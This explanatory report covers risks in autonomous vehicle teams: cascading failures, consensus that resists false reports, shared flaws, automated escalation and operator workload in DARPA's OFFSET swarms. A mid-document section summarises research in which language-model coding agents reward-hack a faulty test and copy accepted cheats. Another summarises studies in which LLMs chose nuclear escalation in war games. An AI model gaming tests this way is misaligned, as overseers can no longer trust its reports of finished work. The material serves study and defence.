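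Some commercial adaptive cruise control is not string stable, meaning that a disturbance can grow as it passes from car to car. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) recorded how a 2015 luxury electric car followed another car and fitted a model to the data. The model was not string stable at either the shortest or the longest following distance. Some disturbances still died out in simulated lines of moderate length, so a test with only one pattern of braking could miss the problem.

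*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) simulated lines of cars and recorded the system as dropping out when the gap between two cars fell to zero or when a car slowed below the minimum speed at which its cruise control works. In the second case a driver takes over, but an unmanned escort has no driver to do so.

The leader should broadcast its speed to every follower so that they can all start slowing at once. Jamming would block the broadcast, so the vehicles should also widen their gaps when they stop receiving it.

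#### Estimating the risk of a cascade

Small random disturbances constantly affect real vehicles. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for estimating how much one failure raises the risk of others. Its example is a team that uses consensus to agree on a meeting time. Because messages arrive late and disturbances continue, the members' times never match exactly. A member counts as failed if its time differs from the team's average by more than a set tolerance.

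Disturbances pass between members, so their errors are correlated. If member *i* has a known error *y*ᵢ, the expected error of member *j* is

*ρ*(*σ*ⱼ/*σ*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ

and the uncertainty that remains is *σ*ⱼ√(1 − *ρ*²). Here *σ* is the standard deviation of each member's error, and *ρ* is their correlation, which the method calculates from the team's links and the message delay.

Suppose both standard deviations are one minute, the correlation is 0.6 and the tolerance is three minutes. Normally, *j* has a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. If *i* is four minutes off, the expected error of *j* rises to 2.4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its chance of failing rises to about 23 per cent. The method then averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, so the result reflects both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. When another member fails, the software adjusts the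 existing estimates instead of starting again, which takes much less computing in large teams.

In simulated teams of 20, the links between members affected which ones were most at risk. When members were linked in a line, risk fell with distance from the failed member. When all messages went through one central member, that member had the highest risk. Adding links did not always help, because delayed messages can make the errors of closely linked members more alike. Liu and colleagues also derived a minimum risk that no arrangement of links can go below for a given delay, and none of 10,000 randomly generated networks did. Designers can use this minimum to reject an impossible safety target early. The method assumes that every message has the same delay and that the links stay fixed, but a vehicle that crashes or loses its radio changes the links.

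Three of the same researchers had earlier studied physical collisions. *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication* (Liu, Somarakis and Motee, 2023) modelled a line of 20 vehicles and added one communication link at a time. Longer links reduced the risk of a first collision more, but a medium-length link did most to stop one collision from leading to others, so the same network can't minimise both risks. When vehicles communicated only with their immediate neighbours, collisions scattered along the line were more dangerous than the same number in one cluster.

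When every vehicle in the model communicated with every other, the gap next to a collision was safer than usual, because a vehicle that has come too close to the one ahead has moved away from the one behind. This result shows how abstract the model is. On a road, the two wrecked vehicles would also stop abruptly, and the next vehicle might not have enough room to brake.

### False reports

A vehicle plans to drive at 11 metres per second and receives 10, 10, 12 and 100 from its neighbours. The 100 may come from a broken sensor or a radio that an opponent controls. If the vehicle averages all four values with its own, it gets 28.6. If it first discards the highest and lowest of its neighbours' values, it averages 10, 12 and its own 11, and stays at 11.

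LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, turned this idea into a consensus rule. Designers choose a number *F*, the most members that they expect to send false values. In each round, a vehicle takes these steps:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
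3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

The vehicle can apply the rule without information about which neighbours are faulty or how the rest of the network is connected. The rule also keeps the honest vehicles' values within the range of their starting values. If the vehicle kept a false value higher than every honest one, it would also have discarded *F* values at least as high, which must be false too. There would then be *F* + 1 false values, but the designers assumed at most *F*.

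#### The network condition

Vehicles that discard extreme values can stay in a safe range but never agree, even if none of them sends a false value. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight vehicles in two groups of four. Each vehicle has links to every other vehicle in its own group and to two in the other group, and *F* is 2. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every vehicle discards the two values from the other group as extremes. The groups never agree, even though splitting the network would require removing five vehicles.

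What matters is therefore whether enough vehicles hear directly from outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call the exact condition (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness. For any two separate groups of vehicles in the team, at least one of these statements must be true:

- Every vehicle in one group has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside that group.
- Every vehicle in the other group has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside that group.
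- The two groups together contain at least *F* + 1 vehicles that each have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

This works because the condition applies when the vehicles with the highest values form one group and those with the lowest form the other. Since at most *F* vehicles are faulty, the condition ensures that at least one honest vehicle in these groups has *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. That vehicle discards at most *F* of their values, so it uses at least one, which moves its own value towards the middle. As this repeats, the spread among the honest vehicles shrinks to zero. If the condition fails, some combinations of starting values and faulty vehicles prevent the team from ever agreeing.

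If one vehicle in a team of four may send false reports, a line, star or ring network fails the condition, while a fully connected network meets it. Protecting against false reports therefore requires extra links, which use more radio time and can make the team less tolerant of delay.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that the rule still works when each vehicle has up to *F* faulty neighbours if, for any two separate groups of vehicles, at least one vehicle has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. The whole team can contain more than *F* faulty vehicles. Even for *F* = 1, a team needs at least five vehicles to meet this condition. The condition applies to a fixed network in which a faulty vehicle sends the same value to all its neighbours, as it would by radio broadcast.

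Vehicles can easily break such a condition by moving apart. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lets the robots move only in ways that preserve the condition, just as they would preserve a safety distance. This helps when distance breaks the links, but it can't restore a link that an opponent is jamming.

Setting *F* too low badly weakens the defence. If a second neighbour also reports 100 and the vehicle still discards only one value at each end, the average could be (11 + 12 + 100)/3 = 41. A false value of 12 would go unnoticed, but it can do little harm. The rule can also discard a correct value. If only one vehicle has detected that a bridge is out and proposes a speed of zero, its neighbours discard that value as an extreme. The rule suits quantities on which honest members should roughly agree, such as speed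 or clock time. Warnings need a separate channel, where one report is enough to make the others slow down and check.

### Shared flaws

Suppose each of 20 vehicles has a 5 per cent chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, six or more vehicles fail in only about 0.03 per cent of missions. If all the failures come from one software flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of appearing, all 20 vehicles fail in 5 per cent of missions. The average loss is one vehicle per mission in both cases, so a maintenance report that gave only the average would not show the difference. When vehicles can share a flaw, testing 20 of them also gives less evidence of reliability than testing 20 that fail independently.

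The usual countermeasure is diversity. The next table shows what happens if engineers divide the 20 vehicles equally among several versions of the software, each with its own 5 per cent chance of a flaw that stops every vehicle using it.

| Software | Half or more of the vehicles stop | All 20 stop |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 5% | 5% |
| Two versions | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Four versions | 1.4% | 0.0006% |

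With two versions, the team is much less likely to lose everything but almost twice as likely to lose half its vehicles. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many vehicles the mission needs. These figures are correct only if the versions fail independently. Two companies may use the same map, programming library or satellite signals, so one problem could still stop every vehicle.

Diversity also makes partners unfamiliar again, because policies from different developers may follow different conventions. Staggered updates avoid some of this problem. If engineers install a new version in five vehicles first, a flaw in it affects at most five vehicles, provided that the old and new versions work together. A flaw can spread widely before anyone notices it, as with the identification fault on USS Gettysburg, which the Navy then found on other ships.

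Language-model agents often share a model even when they have different jobs. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. A second agent's approval is therefore weak evidence that the first agent is right if both run on the same model.

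A shared flaw can also turn task reallocation into a series of losses. Suppose a steep cliff in one search area makes the navigation software crash. The first aircraft goes down, its neighbour takes over the area and goes down too, and the team keeps sending replacements. A simple rule to suspend a task after two losses until the operator decides what to do would prevent most of the damage.

### Copied behaviour

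Software agents can also learn bad behaviour from a teammate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test and returning the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

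In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the instructions for teams, only 4 of 68 agents did.

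Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label matters, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents a program that passes the test.

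Vaid tested how cheating spreads from one agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the programs of six neighbours. One agent was told to cheat in every round, and the record carried no labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Some of this cheating may be a response to seeing others fail rather than imitation. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

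Warnings work best before a cheat has been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

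These experiments are good evidence that some language models copy cheating, but not that all do. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

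The results have little relevance to vehicles that run hand-written rules, because an escort with ordinary avoidance software cannot read a teammate's trick and adopt it. They are more relevant to language-model agents that plan for a team and share a record of finished work. For example, an automatic check might count a road as inspected once an agent attaches a photograph. If one agent attaches an old photograph and the check accepts it, the others might do the same. Comparing each photograph with the aircraft's flight log would serve as the hidden test. The risk is plausible, but Vaid tested only programming problems.

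### When opposing forces react to each other

A reaction can also escalate between opposing forces. Suppose two countries patrol a strait with automated boats, and each side's software answers every move with one 20 per cent stronger. After 20 replies, the response is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times as strong as the first move, which may have been a navigation error. If each reply takes two seconds, this takes 40 seconds. If a person spends five minutes approving each reply, it takes 100 minutes, enough time for the two governments to talk.

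Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the fast version a "flash war". He compares it to flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. In a *Foreign Policy* article that CNAS (2018) excerpts, he points out that regulators can stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but no equivalent safeguard exists on a battlefield. CNAS (2021) adds that combat too fast for humans to control could make a war harder to end.

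According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Scharre argues that competition could lead armed forces to remove people from these decisions, because each side fears that a slower force will lose. Scharre does not claim that they want to do so. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its opponents' machines made faster but worse decisions.

#### Evidence from games

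*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, explored the problem in a wargame. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which an opponent could misread. The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A single exploratory wargame can show how such escalation might happen, but not how often it would.

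Language models have since played the leaders themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64 per cent of its games. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of choices.

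All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a severe nuclear action. The other side saw the resulting action but not that it was accidental, which illustrates how a fault can spread to an opponent.

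GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its typical peak was nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, but above the level of a strategic nuclear threat in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

#### Objections

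The games are highly artificial. Payne's always produced a winner, decided by the final balance between the sides if neither won outright, which may have given the models little reason to concede. No people played the same game, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have been less aggressive, although Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could gain by reacting faster, and the results reflect only the models' choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control.

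The comparison with financial markets has limits too. A trading program can act in milliseconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a force eventually runs out of drones. Software could still order an attack instantly, so the danger is greatest where weapons are already close to their targets.

Other researchers doubt that speed would be the main cause of a war. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence to fail rather than cause the failure. It also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict, which is compatible with Scharre's concern. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the speed of autonomous weapons as one of several feared causes of instability, along with changed perceptions of the balance of power and planners'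 reliance on opaque AI recommendations.

Pausing for human judgment is valuable but doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The captain of USS Vincennes had more than three and a half minutes to decide and still shot down an airliner. A pause helps much less if people keep looking at the same wrong label instead of using the time to get new information or contact the other side.

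Software can also pause or respond less strongly. In the strait, one country could stop the growth alone by answering each move at 80 per cent of its strength. A full exchange would multiply the response by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the confrontation would slowly fade. Neither side could test this beforehand against the other's real software, and Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that failures between organisations' agents can fall outside any one organisation's controls. Responding less strongly would also be dangerous if the first move was a real attack, so a country would probably want a person to decide when to abandon the weaker response.

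## How one operator directs many vehicles

Nobody can watch fifty vehicles at once, so developers let an operator give the team goals, areas, limits and priorities, and leave the steering to software. In DARPA's OFFSET exercises, one commander could direct about a hundred real and simulated vehicles this way. However, the commanders had helped build the system, and a crew of colleagues did much of the other work. The number of vehicles one person can handle depends mainly on how often the vehicles need help and how long the operator takes to understand what has gone wrong.

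### From steering to assigning goals

The operator of a team like the one in the valley search sets a goal (find the lost patrol), an area (the sixteen squares), limits (stay 500 metres from the village) and priorities (search the squares along the stream first). Steering all four aircraft directly would mean correcting the course, height and speed of each one every few seconds. The limits stay in force when the operator is busy or out of contact. The team uses the priorities to decide what to skip when it can't do everything. For example, if C crashes and the others have too little battery left to cover all its squares, they can skip the least important ones without asking the operator.

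Operators can also call a "play", a group behaviour that engineers have programmed in advance. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), describes operators calling plays during a mission to deal with immediate problems. According to Oregon State University, Julie Adams, a roboticist who worked on OFFSET, compares the operator to an American football quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

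An order can be as simple as a mark on a map. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, and each vehicle keeps adjusting its path so that the time the swarm spends in each region matches the operator's priorities. The researchers tried this at an OFFSET exercise in December 2019. They argue that the operator doesn't have to supervise the swarm constantly, but they left measuring the operator's mental effort to later work.

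### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise while maintaining the required performance. A simple estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs for each intervention:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one operator can direct 60/10 + 1 = 7 vehicles. After helping the first vehicle, the operator has 60 seconds to help the other six before the first needs attention again.

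This timetable has no slack. If a radio fault makes all seven vehicles need help at once, the last one waits 60 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres. Even ordinary variation causes queues. If both times follow exponential distributions with the same averages as before, a vehicle waits about 16 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle 19 per cent of the time, because requests sometimes bunch together and at other times none arrive.

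The operator also has to work out what is happening before giving an order. If the operator needs 15 seconds to find the vehicle on the map, remember its task and see why it has stopped, each intervention takes 25 seconds instead of 10. The estimate then falls to 3.4, which rounds down to three vehicles.

Barnes and colleagues point out that neglect and interaction times are useful only if operators can schedule their attention, which is often impractical in combat. According to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), the limit on how many vehicles one operator can direct varies too much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour for one number to apply to all teams.

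The estimate can also be too low, because it assumes that every vehicle needs separate attention. If one order serves a group of ten, an operator who can handle seven groups could direct seventy vehicles. This works only if the groups deal with most of their own faults, because ten vehicles that each need help once a minute produce a request every six seconds on average, however the operator groups them.

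### OFFSET's vehicles and controls

Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, people's workload rose and their performance often fell as they supervised more ground robots. OFFSET let researchers see whether group commands changed this. The programme held six field exercises, the last in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Raytheon BBN led one team and Northrop Grumman led the other. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists the Raytheon BBN team's vehicles, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists the Northrop Grumman team's.

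| Vehicles at the final exercise | Raytheon BBN team | Northrop Grumman team |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicles | 44 | 97 |
| Multi-rotor drones | 139 | 158 |
| Vertical take-off aeroplanes | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 183 | 274 |

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the teams used more than 300 of the 457 at once in their combined operations.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the Raytheon BBN team's commanders and describe how the commander controlled the team's vehicles in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The vehicles were small commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900, and the drones among them could fly for 10 to 20 minutes on one battery. The vehicles had to gather information around the town, then locate and secure a "high-value target".

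The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and used handheld controllers to turn, enlarge or shrink it. Pointing at a vehicle showed its type, battery level and current task. To inspect a building, the commander selected it and ordered a "Surveil" play. Software picked suitable drones nearby, normally four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander could also choose the vehicles by hand, which took longer. For the start of a mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, and the commander triggered each phase when conditions were right.

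### Launch and mission failures

The Raytheon BBN team had hoped to bring 250 vehicles, but that many would not have fitted into the launch area, which DARPA had deliberately kept small. The vehicles had to be spaced apart because their positions from satellite navigation could be wrong by up to five metres. Brown and Adams calculated before the exercise that the expected area could hold 206 vehicles at the team's safety distances.

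On 16 November, 91 real vehicles were ready and the commander tried to launch as many as possible at once. Many blocked each other's routes, and the blocked drones hovered, using up battery, while their software searched for a way out. Most of these blockages lasted less than 30 seconds, but the commander still moved some drones to a different height and gave others new tasks. In simulations, launching in two or three waves usually reduced the time vehicles spent blocked, but more waves sometimes increased it again, probably because drones from the first waves were already coming back.

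Simulated threats also put many vehicles out of action within minutes. DARPA had placed markers around the town to represent hostile people and explosive devices, and some could disable a vehicle that came too close. A person then had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the drones, while other people replaced batteries.

The next day went worse. The mobile-phone network that linked the vehicles failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half, and restarting it required restarting every vehicle. When the team finally launched its drones, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, the commander's display showed no current positions for several minutes. Some of the older drones fell, probably because the wind had tilted them too far, and the commander tried to recall the rest of that model. On another occasion, the position data were at least half a minute old.

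### How hard the commanders worked

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Software combined these data with the noise level in the room to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload and none showed underload.

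The average understates overload in the busiest periods. In the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November, while visitors watched and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5 per cent during the rest of the shift. The longest overload of the exercise, at four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander was struggling with faulty software and no more than two real drones had taken off.

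Faults and fiddly tasks seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the number of vehicles did. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic selection of drones. During an early shift, it offered real and simulated drones for the same task, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. A wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

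The workload estimates are rough. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker into the headset, so they filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the work. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift, and stress probably inflated the estimates of physical work by raising the commanders' heart rates. These errors could have raised or lowered the total, so the measurements are better evidence that overload came in short bursts than of how common it was.

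Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can direct 100 vehicles, but that figure includes simulated ones. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 after the team had added 30 simulated vehicles. Simulated vehicles could not block each other or crash in the wind. The largest fleet, 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders.

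### What the commanders did not have to decide

The vehicles planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. DARPA's markers were AprilTags, square printed codes that a camera reads easily. The software looked up each code's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to judge from a blurred picture whether someone was a civilian or a fighter. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that must recognise real objects, and sometimes misidentifies them, could raise the operator's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network had too little capacity.

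Other people did much of the remaining work. A colleague sometimes told the commander which building to inspect, and others watched for danger and swapped batteries. It took about a dozen people to run the Northrop Grumman team's swarm: the swarm commander, a swarm operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff.

The results also come from only two commanders, who had both worked on the system since 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week and considered themselves good video-game players. Even so, about 4.8 per cent of one commander's estimates showed overload, compared with 1.7 per cent of the other's. Part of that difference arose because the first commander worked the two hardest shifts. But Barnes and colleagues report from several simulation studies that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's own attention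 all affect how well people work with software agents. OFFSET is good evidence that a well-trained person can direct a very large group for a few hours, but weak evidence about how a tired infantry soldier with a week's training would manage under fire.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon now wants software that ordinary troops can use to command mixed fleets. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The challenge offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for many kinds of vehicle (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and those that fail one drop out.

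Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives examples, from the guidance for companies, of orders the software must carry out. One is for five craft to take up a diagonal formation. Another is for vehicles to stay put and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. The second is harder because the software has to store the condition, keep checking for it and recognise a threat when one appears. Spoken orders suit troops whose hands and eyes are busy, but the software has to understand them over the noise of battle.

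The guidance also requires the software to work when communication links are intermittent, and to show operators realistic information about communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Such information would have helped the OFFSET commander whose map was half a minute out of date. A display that shows an aircraft at its last reported position should also show how old the report is and whether a new order can reach the aircraft.

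In November 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the competition was still under way. Evaluators were testing each entry live and considering whether it reduced the operator's workload and worked with different unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, so there is no public evidence yet that any entry lets one person command more vehicles safely. Other programmes are already preparing to use the Orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems* reports that a competition for armed unmanned boats, with proposals due on 29 November, asked for control software compatible with it.

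Swarm Aero (2026) announced that one operator had used its Legion software to command air and sea vehicles at a Navy exercise in Florida, where the software connected seven different platforms. The company also says that people can control full missions after a few hours of using it. It published no workload measurements and did not say how often the operator had to step in, so the announcement shows that the connections worked but tells us little about how demanding the job was.

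### A spoken order with two meanings

Plain-language orders are quick to give because they leave out details. Suppose the operator of the valley search says, "Search the wood by the bridge and the farm." This could mean one wood near both the bridge and the farm, or two places, the wood by the bridge and the farm. If the patrol is sheltering in a barn at the farm and the software uses the first meaning, no aircraft searches the barn, and the team reports, correctly by that reading, that it has finished. Language models can also drop part of an order while planning, but here the order itself was unclear.

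A read-back could catch the mistake before the aircraft leave. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions for this reason. But the reply "Searching the wood by the bridge and the farm" would be useless, because it has the same two meanings. The software should describe its plan: "A and B will search the wood, four squares, until 14:20. Nobody will search the farm." A map with the four squares shaded would make the gap even easier to see. The read-back should account for every place the operator named, including those the team will not visit.

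Checking the plan also takes time. If it adds 10 seconds to a 10-second intervention, the fan-out estimate drops from seven vehicles to four. The software could therefore ask the operator only when an instruction has two plausible meanings or when a mistake would be hard to undo. It can often save time by starting on the part that both meanings share. In this case, the aircraft can fly to the wood while the operator answers the question about the farm.

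A read-back doesn't help if the operator approves it without looking at it, or if the operator and the software share a wrong assumption. Barnes and colleagues warn that software may misread an operator's intent because its model of the world differs from the operator's. If the valley has two bridges and the software's map has only one, the software has no basis for prompting the operator to specify which one. A shaded map would still reveal the error to an operator who knows the valley.

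### Alerts and sudden changes in numbers

OFFSET's commanders could not look at every vehicle, so the system played sounds for important events and announced failed tasks in a synthetic voice. With many vehicles, such alerts can take up most of an operator's time. If each of 100 vehicles sends one every 20 minutes, the operator gets five a minute. If each alert takes 10 seconds, that is 50 seconds of every minute.

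Grouping alerts by cause helps more than making them louder. When a network failure cuts off 40 drones, the operator needs one message that reports the failure and lists the affected drones, instead of 40 messages about lost contact. The software should also rank an alert that needs a decision within 20 seconds above one that can wait ten minutes. But a filter that hides minor alerts can also hide a pattern, such as ten weak batteries in the same hour, which may mean that the charger is faulty.

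The number of vehicles can also change abruptly when some crash or reconnect. Hunt and colleagues studied the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

When the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, workload tended to stay higher than when people had already been watching the smaller group. When the number rose by two or four, people tended to report the same workload as usual or less. These effects on workload disappeared with larger jumps, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more. One participant described feeling "stressed and panicked" when more drones appeared.

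The differences after small changes were modest, and watching short clips is much simpler than running a mission. The researchers also acknowledge that software could easily detect a missing drone. Still, the results support returning reconnected vehicles to an operator's supervision a few at a time. They also suggest that an operator who has just lost part of a team may need a moment before taking on new work, even with fewer vehicles to watch.

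### Handing over and sharing control

When one operator takes over from another, the handover should include the goals and limits in force, orders still to come, known faults and any unanswered questions. The incoming operator can read these back before taking control. A map of the vehicles would not show that the outgoing operator might have promised to keep an area clear, noticed that one camera is unreliable or given an order that starts in ten minutes. On USS Gettysburg, the operators who took over in a shift change while the jets were returning had no warning that the identification system was faulty.

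The software also has to make clear who is in charge during a handover. If both operators can give orders, one may send an aircraft north while the other sends it home. If neither has taken responsibility, nobody is supervising the actions that go ahead unless someone vetoes them. It is safer for the first operator to keep control until the second accepts it, and for the team to postpone irreversible actions until then. OFFSET had one unplanned handover, when an equipment failure made the second commander take over a few minutes into a shift, but the researchers collected no workload data that day.

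The researchers learned more from the shift on 18 November, when two commanders divided the team's area, one taking the western half and the other the eastern half. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. The western commander felt that sharing reduced the workload, and all of that commander's workload estimates were in the normal range. The eastern commander, whose workload the researchers did not measure, found the shift harder. That commander had to warn the other about possible conflicts, and sometimes could not tell which of them had caused something near the boundary. Labelling every order with its sender's name would have solved this last problem.

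### Stepping in after a long quiet period

A more reliable team needs less help, which leaves its operator with little to do for long periods. When something goes wrong, the operator has to notice the alert, work out the situation and give an order. Suppose this takes 5, 15 and 10 seconds. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time. If the alert sounds when the aircraft is 400 metres from the restricted area around the village, the aircraft will be 200 metres past the boundary when the order to turn arrives. To prevent this, the alert has to come earlier, or the aircraft has to stop and wait for the order.

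OFFSET can't show how well operators cope with underload, or too little work, because its commanders never recorded it. Adams and colleagues and Hunt and colleagues both note that underload can harm performance. Hunt and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which people controlling drones did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. Designers could therefore give operators occasional useful tasks, such as checking a photograph or choosing the next area. False alarms would also keep operators busy, but would teach them to ignore alerts.

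Operators handle planned interventions more easily than unexpected ones. Operators of the Ukrainian supply drones take manual control for the last minutes of each mission, so they can prepare for it. The software can also give operators time to prepare for problems that develop slowly, for instance by warning them five minutes before a battery runs out.

Designers must also choose what happens if nobody responds. An aircraft near the village can hover or turn back, because little is lost by waiting. Missile defence may not allow a delay. Barnes and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the operator can override the automatic system until a time limit, after which the system acts by itself. If that limit is 20 seconds, an operator who needs 30 to understand the screen has no real chance to use the override.

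## How operators decide whether to trust a team

An operator with only seconds to override a team can't check its work first, so the decision depends largely on whether the operator trusts it. That trust helps only if it matches how reliable the team is in the current conditions. In experiments, people often lost trust in a whole group because of one faulty member, and they judged swarms partly by how orderly the swarms looked. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and the results of the few studies with military pilots differ somewhat from the rest.

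### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal even though the outcome is uncertain and the person could suffer if the system fails. Reliance is an action, such as accepting a team's report without checking it. Trustworthiness is how well the system can do the job, which Lee and See call its "true capabilities".

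Trust and reliance don't always go together. Suppose the team in the valley search marks a square as empty. An operator who distrusts the report may accept it anyway because three other alerts are waiting, while one who trusts it may still check the photograph because standing orders require it. Lee and See therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from the intention to rely on a system and the act of relying on it. They note that a shortage of time can stop an operator from carrying out the intention. Operators' self-confidence also affects reliance, since someone who trusts the software may trust their own judgment more.

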